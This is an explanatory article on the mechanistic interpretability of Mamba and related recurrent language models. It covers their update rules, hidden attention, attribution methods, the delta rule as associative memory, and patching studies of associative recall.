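# Mechanistic interpretability of state-space models such as Mamba

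## How state-space language models work and how researchers take them apart

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, so it must carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Transformers, the dominant design, do this with attention, which keeps a record of every token and uses the whole record at each step. A state-space model (SSM) instead keeps a fixed-size array of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates it at each token by a linear rule. The idea comes from control theory, and *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) gave it the form that most interpretability researchers have studied since.

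Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and then test them. Researchers developed most of their tools on transformers, where the attention weights give at least an initial indication of which tokens influenced which others. A recurrent model does not provide this information directly, so researchers have to derive it.

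### A growing cache and a fixed state

At each attention layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token and stores both in the KV cache, which grows as the context gets longer. When a new token arrives, the layer compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax), and returns the weighted average of the values. Gu and Dao argue that attention is effective because it does not compress the context, and that it uses a lot of compute and memory for the same reason. A recurrent model uses less of both, but its performance is limited by what its state has kept.

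The model dimensions listed in Danielle and Paulo's walkthrough of Mamba on the Alignment Forum and Wang and Reid's *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) show how large the difference is. Mamba-2.8B, the largest of the original models, has 64 blocks, each with 5,120 channels and 16 state numbers per channel, so its state holds about 5.2 million numbers however long the text is. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of about the same size that often serves as the control, has 32 layers of width 2,560. It stores a key and a value of that width in each layer, or 163,840 numbers per token. The two models store the same amount at 32 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the context length on which both were trained, the transformer stores 64 times as much.

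The KV cache and the recurrent state differ in how they store information as well as in size. The KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so a researcher can test whether a model uses the fifth token by deleting the fifth entry. In a recurrent state, information from all earlier tokens is added together in the same numbers.

### Inside one Mamba block

A Mamba language model is a stack of identical blocks, with no attention layers and no separate feed-forward layers between them. The residual stream runs up through the stack. It is a vector for each token (2,560 numbers in Mamba-2.8B) to which every block adds its output. Wang and Reid put the distinction that matters here briefly: the residual stream is local to one token, while the recurrent state compresses the whole prefix. Each block does its work in this order:

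1. Input projection. The block normalises the token's residual vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which yields two vectors of 5,120 channels. One goes towards the SSM and the other becomes the gate.
2. Short convolution. In each channel, a learned filter takes a weighted sum of the current token's value and the values of the three tokens before it. A smooth nonlinearity, SiLU, follows: it multiplies a number z by the sigmoid of z.
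3. Selective SSM. Each channel updates its 16 state numbers and reads one output number from them.
4. Gate. The second vector from step 1 also passes through SiLU, and the block multiplies the SSM's output by it, channel by channel. Where the gate is near zero, almost nothing gets through for this token.
5. Output projection. A second learned matrix brings the 5,120 channels back to 2,560.
6. Addition. The result joins the residual stream.

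Information can move from one token to another only through the short convolution, which reaches back three tokens, and the SSM, which can reach back any distance.

For a single channel, the SSM consists of two equations:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's value at token t after the short convolution, hₜ is its recurrent state and yₜ is its output. Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ how the new input enters it, and Cₜ how the updated state produces the output. The actual models also add a learned multiple of xₜ directly to the output, bypassing the state. Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ were constants in earlier SSMs, but in Mamba they depend on the current token, which makes it a selective SSM.

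Most of the selectivity comes from one quantity, the step size Δₜ. The layer computes it from the token with a linear map and then a function that keeps it positive, and it sets both of the other two:

Aₜ = exp(Δₜ a) and Bₜ = Δₜ bₜ

The numbers a are learned constants and always negative, so Aₜ lies between 0 and 1. Both bₜ and Cₜ are linear projections of the current token and are shared by all channels in the layer, but each channel has its own step size. If a = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds the new input at a tenth of its strength, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and adds the input at double strength. A large step size therefore replaces most of the state with the current token, whereas with a small one the token has little effect on the state.

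Gu and Dao proved that in the simplest case (one state number, a = −1, b = 1) this is the gate of older recurrent networks, hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ. Their proof uses a slightly more complicated formula for Bₜ than the released code does, which matters to anyone reimplementing the model from the original paper. Lahoti, Li and colleagues later derived the code's formula in *Mamba-3* (2026) and named it exponential-Euler.

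Gu and Dao tested how much selectivity matters on a task they call Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. A Mamba block reached 56.4% accuracy with a non-selective SSM inside and 99.8% with the selective SSM. Both versions included the gate from step 4, so gating alone is not enough to solve the task. This makes sense because the gate acts on one token at a time and cannot change what the state retains.

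### Hidden attention

Because the update is linear in the state, one can substitute the equation for hₜ₋₁ into the equation for hₜ, then the one for hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the first token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this and found that each output is a weighted sum of all inputs so far. The weight of token s in the output at token t is

wₜₛ = Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ

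The weight of token s in the output at token t is how strongly the layer wrote token s into its state, multiplied by every decay since then and by how the layer reads its state at token t. These weights form a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input, called the layer's hidden attention.

Three tokens are enough to see it work. Suppose a channel has a single state number, with a = −1 and bₜ = 1 throughout, and let the step sizes be 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5. The writes B are then 1.0, 0.1 and 0.5 as well. The decays that matter are A₂ = 0.90 and A₃ = 0.61 (A₁ multiplies an empty state). Let the reads C be 1, 1 and 2. The matrix is:

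| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at token 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Output at token 3 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The lower left entry is 2 × 0.61 × 0.90 × 1.0. If the inputs are 3, 5 and −1, the last row gives 3.30 + 0.60 − 1.00 = 2.90. The recurrence gives the same answer. The state goes from 3 to 3.21 to 1.45, and twice 1.45 is 2.90. Token 2 had the largest input but contributed only 0.60 to the output, because its step size was small.

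The table also shows how hidden attention differs from ordinary attention. The rows do not sum to one, because there is no softmax, and with other values of B and C the weights could be negative. More importantly, the weight between two tokens depends on every token between them, whereas the raw score in a transformer depends only on the query and key vectors. A single intervening token with a large step size can therefore reduce the weight to almost zero.

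Every channel also has its own matrix, and with 16 state numbers per channel, each of these is the sum of 16 matrices, one per state number. Ali and colleagues put the total at roughly a thousand times as many as in a transformer. With 5,120 channel matrices per layer, there are too many to inspect individually, so researchers average them or reduce them to a score.

A more serious limitation is that the matrix describes only the SSM. Its columns represent values that have already passed through the short convolution, so the column for token 3 may also mix in tokens 1 and 2. Its rows represent outputs before the gate multiplies them, so a large weight has no effect in a channel whose gate is closed. The matrix also leaves out the output projection and the normalisation.

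In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) present a method of the same name that computes a vector for each pair of tokens, giving the part of a Mamba block's output at token t that comes from its input at token s. Most of the block is easy to decompose this way because the short convolution is already a sum over four tokens, the gate at token t scales every contribution equally, and the output projection is linear. The SiLU between the convolution and the SSM is harder because the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations and were surprised to find that applying SiLU to each token's share gave the smallest error. They also retrained a version of Mamba without that SiLU, for which the decomposition is exact, and report that it performed as well as the original. In Mamba-2, which has an additional normalisation after the gate, they treat the normalisation's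 scaling as fixed once the output is known.

Researchers tested LaTIM on copying, where each output token has exactly one correct source and a good map is a clean diagonal. For Mamba-2, average precision rose from 0.49 with plain hidden attention to 0.86 with the best version of LaTIM. For Mamba-1, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.47. This is still poor, which is a reason for caution with Mamba-1 heatmaps on tasks where the correct sources are not known in advance.

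*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. This technique passes a prediction's score backwards through the network, giving each input token a share. The shares should add up to the original score, but in Mamba they do not. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the SiLU, the selective SSM and the gate. They correct it at the SiLU by treating the sigmoid factor as a constant, and in the selective SSM by doing the same with Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which makes the naive rule count the relevance twice, so they pass back only half. They also use separate rules for normalisation and the short convolution. MambaLRP outperformed the alternatives they tried for explaining text and image classifications, but it scored only 0.22 on Pitorro and Treviso's copying test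 with Mamba-1. These results are compatible because MambaLRP targets evidence for a label, which is different from alignment between pairs of tokens.

Both methods hold the step sizes, reads and writes fixed at the values they took on the text in question, so they miss a token's influence through those values. For example, a full stop might trigger a large step size and clear the state, changing everything that follows. Neither method would attribute the clearing to the full stop, because it acted through Aₜ and not through xₜ. To detect such an effect, a researcher has to change something in the network and observe what happens.

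### Mamba's relatives and the hybrid models

Several other architectures follow the same scheme of decay, write and read. They differ mainly in what happens to the old state.

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) simplified the decay for Mamba-2. All 64 or 128 channels in a head share one decay number per token, whereas Mamba-1 has a separate one for each number in each channel's state. The simpler rule runs 2 to 8 times faster and allows a state at least eight times as large. It also gives researchers one hidden-attention matrix per head to study, in which C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value.

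Mamba-3, from Lahoti and colleagues, writes a mixture of the current and previous tokens' inputs to its state at each step, so it does not need the short convolution. Its state is complex-valued, so an update can rotate the state as well as shrink it, which helps with state tracking. A variant with several inputs and outputs per channel does more computation for each read of the state.

RWKV grew out of a different attempt to approximate attention. It uses a "token shift", a learned blend of each token with the one before, instead of a short convolution. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a separate decay for each channel and an extended form of the delta rule, an update that removes what the state holds under a key before writing the new value. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet use the simpler form.

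*xLSTM* (2024) updates the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, with exponential gates and two kinds of cell. The mLSTM stores information about past tokens in a matrix, and each new token adds a product of a key and a value to it. The sLSTM has scalar memory cells that feed back into one another. The mLSTM omits this feedback so that training can run in parallel.

Developers of large models now rarely rely on recurrent layers alone. They build hybrid models, in which most layers are recurrent and a minority use softmax attention, so only those few need a KV cache. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, was an early large example in 2024, with 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. The TII lab's Falcon-H1 followed in 2025, with recurrent and attention heads side by side in the same layer. In early 2026, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* listed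 Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4, and described a trend that everyone seemed to be adopting at once.

Several of these families use similar proportions. The largest Qwen3.5 has 60 layers, arranged in 15 groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer (Raschka, *hybrid attention*). Kimi Linear has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, and 7 of attention. Upstage's Solar Open 2, from mid-2026, uses Kimi's layer in the same three-to-one pattern. Qwen3.6 still uses Gated DeltaNet, and traeai's *LLM 研究论文* (2026) calls it probably the most popular open-weight series of this kind. NVIDIA still uses Mamba-2 layers, including in the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra and the newer Nemotron 3.5.

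Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small, fully open hybrids on 30 November 2026, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with checkpoints saved during training, which suits interpretability work on a modest budget. Tools have begun to catch up too. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module* adds Qwen3.5 to a library that researchers use to record and edit activations.

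Hybrid models are harder to analyze because a fact from earlier in the text can reach the current token through a recurrent state or a KV cache. Wang and Reid warn that their combined reading of the state and residual stream is incomplete for Nemotron because it omits the cache.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Suppose a model reads "Anna's key is red. Ben's key is blue. Anna's key is" and continues with "red". Where did the model store the colour in the meantime?

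Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, tests whether a particular activation carries a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on this prompt, in which Anna's key is red, and on a second one in which it is green. During the second run, the researcher replaces one activation, such as the recurrent state of layer 30 after the first sentence, with its counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes from "green" to "red", that state carried the colour. If the answer stays "green", the colour either travelled through other layers or had enough copies elsewhere to survive the replacement.

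Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. For example, one can set the output of layer 30 to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts or its value on an unrelated text. Zero is the crudest choice, since the later layers may never have received such an input in training. Almost any ablation makes the model slightly worse, so the result also needs a baseline. Wang and Reid, for example, remove selected directions from a state and use the removal of random directions as a control.

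A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. In this case, the researcher would collect the layer-30 state from a few thousand prompts with keys of different colours and train the probe to predict the colour. High accuracy would show that the state contains information about the colour, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out more generally that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

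Patching is less precise in recurrent models because a patched state carries everything the layer has kept from the prefix, including both Anna's name and the colour of her key. With the unrolled sum, a researcher can intervene more precisely by deleting only the term Cₜ (Aₜ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ xₛ, which is the counterpart of blocking one attention link in a transformer.

Induction is the transformer mechanism that researchers most often compare their findings against. Gu and Dao give the standard example, in which a text contains "Harry Potter" and the model should predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Transformers do this with two attention heads in successive layers. At "Potter", the first head copies the identity of the preceding token, "Harry", into the residual stream. At the second "Harry", the query of the other head, called the induction head, matches this information. The induction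 head then retrieves "Potter" and raises its probability as the next token.

Recurrent layers can solve the same task. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and it remained perfect on sequences of just over a million. None of the other models held up beyond twice the training length, though memory limits stopped the tests of the attention models at 16,384 tokens. The vocabulary had only 16 tokens, so the model had little to remember, and the result is limited evidence about long contexts in real text. The perfect score also doesn't show how the model solves the task. The short convolution, which already mixes each token with the ones just before it, could do the job of the first head, and the SSM could do the job of the second. But the SSM might also do both steps, or the solution might have no counterpart in a transformer.

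## The recurrent state as an associative memory

To predict "Potter" after a second "Harry", a recurrent layer must have stored the pair in its state so that "Harry" retrieves "Potter". The simplest recurrent layer that can do this is linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that, apart from normalisation, linear attention performs the same computation as a design from the early 1990s in which one network repeatedly updates the weights of another. On this view, the recurrent state is a weight matrix that the layer updates with every token and uses as a lookup table.

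### Storing pairs in a matrix

Like a transformer, linear attention computes a key k, a value v and a query q for each token. Instead of caching the key and value, it multiplies them together and adds the result to a state matrix S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The term vkᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. To read, the layer multiplies the state by the query. Since the state is just the sum of all the outer products so far, the output is

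Sₜqₜ = v₁(k₁·qₜ) + v₂(k₂·qₜ) + … + vₜ(kₜ·qₜ)

Each stored value comes back in proportion to the dot product of its key with the query. Now suppose that all keys have length 1 and the query equals one of them, kⱼ. Then the output is

Skⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the target value and the sum is interference. For arbitrary values, the interference disappears only if all the other keys are orthogonal to kⱼ. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually orthogonal keys, so Schlag and colleagues concluded that a layer storing more than d pairs will make retrieval errors.

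Errors start well before that if the keys are not orthogonal. For 128-dimensional keys in random directions, a typical dot product is about 0.09, and 32 other random values of equal length produce interference about half as large as the wanted value. A language model can tolerate some interference because it only has to make the right token the most likely one. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) works out how much interference small Mamba models can tolerate, and describes the models as learning a kind of hashing.

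Retrieval errors can occur with only two stored pairs. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If their values are 1 and 2, the state is (1, 0) after the first pair and (2.2, 1.6) after the second. Reading with the first key then returns 2.2 instead of 1, and reading with the second returns 2.6 instead of 2.

Softmax attention also mixes these two values. With the first key as the query, the scores are 1 and 0.6, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, and the output is 1.40. But a transformer can reduce the mixing by learning longer query vectors. If the query is ten times as long, the weight on the right entry rises to 0.98 and the output is 1.02. In linear attention, a longer query multiplies the interference and the wanted value by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. To reduce the interference, the layer has to learn keys that overlap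 less or manage what it stores.

### The delta rule

Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the additive update with the delta rule, which dates from 1960. The layer first reads what the state currently returns for the new key, then subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. If keys have length 1 and βₜ = 1, reading with the newest key returns exactly the newest value.

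In the example, the state after the first pair is again (1, 0). Reading it with the second key gives 0.6. The new value is 2, which is 1.4 more, so the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and the state becomes (1.84, 1.12). The second key now returns the correct value, 2, but the first key returns 1.84 instead of 1.

The general formula for this side effect is short. Writing a new pair changes what an older key kᵢ returns by

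β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)(kₜ·kᵢ)

which here is 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. An older entry is safe if its key is orthogonal to the new one, or if the state already returned the right value for the new key. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, makes a related point: because the rule writes only the difference, it leaves the state alone when the pair is already there. The additive rule would store the pair twice and return double the value.

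The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on a recall error. Suppose the state should return v for the key k, and measure the error as

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The derivative of L with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. A step of size β against it gives

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

which is the delta rule. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, set this beside the objective that leads to the additive rule, which is −v·(Sk) up to a constant. Its derivative is −vkᵀ, whatever the state contains. The additive rule therefore has no way of noticing that a read would already return too much.

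The state in the example could, however, store both pairs exactly, since (1, 1.75) would return 1 and 2. The delta rule misses this state because its single gradient step can only move along the newest key. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) generalises the point by treating memorisation as a regression from keys to values over the whole context. Linear attention does not account for the correlations between keys, as a full regression would, and DeltaNet takes one step per token towards the regression's solution. Softmax attention fits the same framework, as a regression that keeps all its data points.

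### Writing, erasing and decaying

The recurrent layers in current models are variations on these two rules. The last column of the table shows what each of the two keys returns in the example, with β = 1. For layers with a single decay number α, the example uses α = 0.5 at the second token.

| Layer | New state | First key, second key |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | 2.20, 2.60 |
| Mamba-2, xLSTM's mLSTM | αS + vkᵀ | 1.70, 2.30 |
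| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | 1.84, 2.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | 1.52, 2.00 |
| RWKV-7 | S(diag(w) − κ(a⊙κ)ᵀ) + vkᵀ | depends on w, a and κ |

The second row leaves out the effect of Mamba-2's step size on the write. Both layers in that row shrink everything in the state by the same factor. As Yang and colleagues point out, a Mamba-2 head that needs to forget one pair must forget all the others to the same degree. DeltaNet has the opposite problem. It replaces one pair at a time and cannot quickly clear the state when the text changes subject. Gated DeltaNet combines the two: with α near 0 it clears the state, and with α near 1 it follows the plain delta rule. (Some versions allow β up to 2, which matters for tracking changing states.)

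The difference also shows up in the hidden attention. In a Mamba-2 head, as in Mamba-1, a token with a strong decay weakens all earlier tokens. In DeltaNet the weight of token s in the output at token t is

βₛ kₛᵀ(I − βₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)qₜ

and a token in between removes only the part of kₛ that lies along its own key. In the example, the first value keeps a weight of 0.64 when the first key reads it back, and the second value leaks in with a weight of 0.6. That gives 0.64 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.84. An output close to the right value can thus come from partial erasure and leakage at once, and a researcher who looks only at the output would not see either.

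RWKV-7 relaxes the delta rule in several ways. Its decay w and erasing strength a are vectors, so each key channel has its own rates. It also uses separate keys for erasing (κ) and writing (k). Peng and colleagues compute κ by multiplying each channel of the key by a learned constant and then normalising. In the released models, these constants range from about −5.3 to 9.4, so the two keys can differ considerably.

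However, Peng and colleagues keep every entry of the decay vector w above 0.545 for stability, so even the fastest decay needs about five tokens to remove 95% of what a channel holds. To measure how much each of these freedoms contributes, they trained small six-layer models without it. The full model reached a validation loss of 2.541. The loss rose to 2.560 with a single key for erasing and writing, to 2.591 with a single erasing strength per head, and to 2.609 with a single decay per head. Separate keys, the most unusual feature of the design, helped least in this test.

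### How much the rule matters after training

Everything above except the RWKV-7 measurements follows from the update equations. These equations don't determine which keys a model will learn, and the keys could matter more than the update rule. If training produced nearly orthogonal keys, the delta rule would have little interference to correct.

DeltaNet attracted little interest until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) made it fast to train. Yang and colleagues then compared models of 1.3 billion parameters on needle tests, in which a model must return one item from a long text. For a passkey in a text of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.8% for DeltaNet, 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4% for Mamba-2. This fits the equations, since Mamba-2's decay reduces the stored passkey at every step, while DeltaNet erases it only where later keys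 overlap with its own. In another test, which required finding a number in about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. The ability to clear the state seems to have helped here. But the models also differ in other ways, and accuracy does not measure what their states contained.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, isolated the effect of the update rule by changing one component at a time. They trained one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers to recall values from a list of 32 pairs. Turning on the erasing term in an RWKV-7 layer raised accuracy by 0.32, but by only 0.03 (0.992 against 0.958) when both versions also had a short convolution. With a better learning rate, the two versions with the convolution scored 1.000 and 0.997.

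The convolution matters so much because the update equation takes a key and its value from the same token, whereas the recall task's key and value are neighbouring tokens. Information from the two tokens has to be combined before the layer can store them as a pair, and the short convolution does this directly. Without it, a comparison between two update rules partly measures how well each can compensate for its absence.

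Boesch and Wee also found that interference can be a failure of training. A two-layer version of their delta-rule model with the convolution scored at chance when it had to retrieve one of only four pairs after a stretch of distractors. The same architecture reached 100% when they trained it with a curriculum that varied the distance between the pairs and the query. The curriculum worked for 7 of 10 random seeds, whereas a denser training signal without it worked for only 1 of 10. The state therefore had room for four pairs, but the models that failed had not learned to keep the distractors from interfering. These results are all at toy scale, and it is unclear how much they carry over to language models. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *M²RNN* that larger recurrent models still trail transformers at retrieval from context.

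### Inside trained states

Few studies have inspected the states of trained language models as memories, and most of these measure the size of the entries or the rank of the matrix. Peng and colleagues ran 1.5-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 on ten long samples from a collection of books. In the two older models, which have decay but no erasing, state entries reached values in the thousands. In RWKV-7 they stayed around 1 and did not grow with the text. One would expect this from a layer that removes old content before writing, but the three versions also differ in other ways. However, *SANE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few entries in a smaller RWKV-7 exploded on text far longer than the model's training length.

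Peng and colleagues also measured the stable rank of the states. A matrix's singular values give its strength along each of a set of independent directions, and the stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. It is near 1 if a single direction dominates and d if all d directions are equally strong. After the first 32 tokens, RWKV-7 had a lower stable rank than its predecessors, even though it does better on tasks that need long memory. Peng and colleagues suggest that it stores information more compactly, but they did not test what the directions contain.

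Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, found a similar concentration in a trained DeltaNet and connected it to the geometry of the keys. They proved that when the keys are spread evenly over their dimensions, the state's stable rank can't fall below a bound that also depends on the values. They also showed that a low rank could do harm by amplifying errors in the query. If the stable rank is a fraction u of its maximum, the worst-case relative error grows by a factor of at least 1/√u between the query and the output. A stable rank of 8 out of 128 would mean at least a fourfold increase.

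Nazari and Rusch then tested whether the models need the whole state. They removed half the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned it briefly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.8 to 16.3 when they chose the channels with their method and rose to 16.9 when they chose at random. The small improvement probably comes from the fine-tuning. But on a needle test of about 4,000 tokens, the score of the model pruned by their method fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. A low stable rank therefore doesn't imply unused memory, since half the state may be unnecessary for predicting the next word of ordinary text but still necessary for recall. The hybrid Qwen3.5 9B kept its perfect needle score after the same reduction, possibly because its attention layers can do the retrieval.

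Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, looked at individual heads in Qwen3-Next, another hybrid. About half the recurrent heads had states of high rank and half of low rank, and it was the same heads whether the text was prose, code or mathematics. Sun and colleagues removed each group in turn:

| Model and test | Intact | Without high-rank heads | Without low-rank heads |
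|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, needle | 93.8% | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 25.0% |
| Thinking, needle | 90.6% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Thinking, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 65.6% | 25.0% |

They conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant and suggest that these heads store every token indiscriminately. The low-rank heads clearly matter more, but the Thinking model lost 28 points on the needle test without its high-rank heads, which is hard to explain if those heads are largely redundant. Every score in the table is a rounded multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions and that the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% came from a single question.

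These results are compatible with those of Nazari and Rusch because "rank" has a different meaning here. Sun and colleagues count the singular values that exceed one ten-thousandth of the largest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 has a rank of 128 by their count but a stable rank of 1.01. The state of a "high-rank" head may therefore have almost all its strength in one direction.

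These rank measurements don't identify stored pairs or show which pair a new write damages. To study individual pairs, researchers have mostly used small models trained on recall tasks. Koren and colleagues projected the state of a small Mamba onto its vocabulary and recovered the table of keys and values from the context. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) patched activations in small DeltaNet models and found that the first layer retrieves the answer directly at the query token, without the two-layer induction of a transformer. An equivalent experiment on a pretrained DeltaNet or RWKV would store a fact, add a second one with a similar key, and check whether the first changes by the amount the delta rule predicts.

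## Associative recall in small trained Mamba models

In an associative recall task, a model reads a list of pairs and then a query. After "fox 2 owl 3 elk 9 owl", for example, it should answer "3". The pairs are randomised for each sequence, so the model can't answer from what it memorised in training. In the multi-query form, several queries follow the list in shuffled order, with filler between them, and the model has to answer them all using one state. The tasks are artificial, but a small model can learn them within hours, and the researcher always knows which earlier token holds the answer.

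### The limit on copying

An earlier negative result concerns an even simpler task, copying. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) had models read a random string and a copy marker and then reproduce the string. They proved by counting that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. The model's output after the marker depends only on its state at that point, so if the state can take M different values, the model can produce at most M different outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᴸ strings of length L, so the model copies a random string correctly with a probability of at most M/Vᴸ. If the state has fewer than L log₂V − 1 bits, the model fails more than half the time.

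The bound doesn't apply to transformers because their KV cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that searches the original string for the last few tokens it has written and copies the token that follows them. Its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. The construction fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the string.

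For real models, the bound is very loose. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 5.2 million numbers in Mamba-2.8B's state, at 16 bits each, could hold about five million tokens. But in the experiments, transformers did much better than fixed-state models even on strings well within the bound. The models had about 160 million parameters, and the strings had up to 300 letters. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits. Transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state model needed. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

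So the trained models were not using the capacity they had. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* attributes part of the problem to training, and presents an initialisation modelled on attention that makes it much easier for Mamba to learn copying and recall. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that recurrent models succeed at both tasks only within a very narrow range of learning rates, which an ordinary search can miss. A low recall score is therefore weak evidence about an architecture unless the training was carefully tuned.

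### Where the key meets its value

Arora and colleagues studied how successful models perform recall. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures on about 100,000 sequences, each with 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 and a single query. They then replaced the relevant key in the list ("owl" in the example) with another one, which made the answer impossible to find, and used activation patching to restore the original activation at one position. They patched the input to the upper layer, after the lower layer had processed the sequence.

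The position that brings the answer back shows how far the lower layer has got:

- At the value ("3"), the lower layer has attached the key to its value, and the upper layer does the retrieval. This is how a transformer's induction heads work.
- At the query (the second "owl"), the lower layer has already retrieved the answer.
- At the key itself, the upper layer does everything.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for each architecture at its best width. Based is a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

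| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 8.2 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 85.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 85.3 |

The split is unusually clear for a patching experiment. Among the Mamba models that learned the task, the only exception was a narrow model of width 32, which retrieved in the upper layer. Of the other architectures, Hyena reached 30% and, like most of these Mamba models, retrieved in the lower layer, while H3 and BaseConv hardly learned the task.

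Arora and colleagues tested whether Mamba needs only one layer for associative recall. A one-layer Mamba got 96.25% of the answers right, and a two-layer Mamba got 91.25%. Attention and Based failed with one layer.

The paper links Mamba's lower score to the smaller capacity of direct retrieval. But the one-layer model scored higher than the two-layer model, so training is at least as likely a cause. DeltaNet's scores also suggest this, since they fell from 85.3% at width 64 to 55.5% at width 128, then rose to 84.8% at width 256.

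### The role of the short convolution

In Mamba, the short convolution combines each key with its value before the SSM stores them. Arora and colleagues narrowed this convolution from its usual width of four tokens. The models still learned recall with a width of two, but not with a width of one, which mixes no tokens together, or with no convolution.

Koren and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simplifying a one-layer Mamba step by step. Accuracy on a multi-query task with 16 pairs stayed at 100% as they fixed the decay at 1 so that nothing faded, removed the gate, removed the SiLU after the convolution, and finally shortened the convolution to two tokens. When they shortened it to one token, accuracy fell to 6%, or about one in 16. They interpret this as the model guessing among the values in the list, because its state still held the values but not which key each belonged to.

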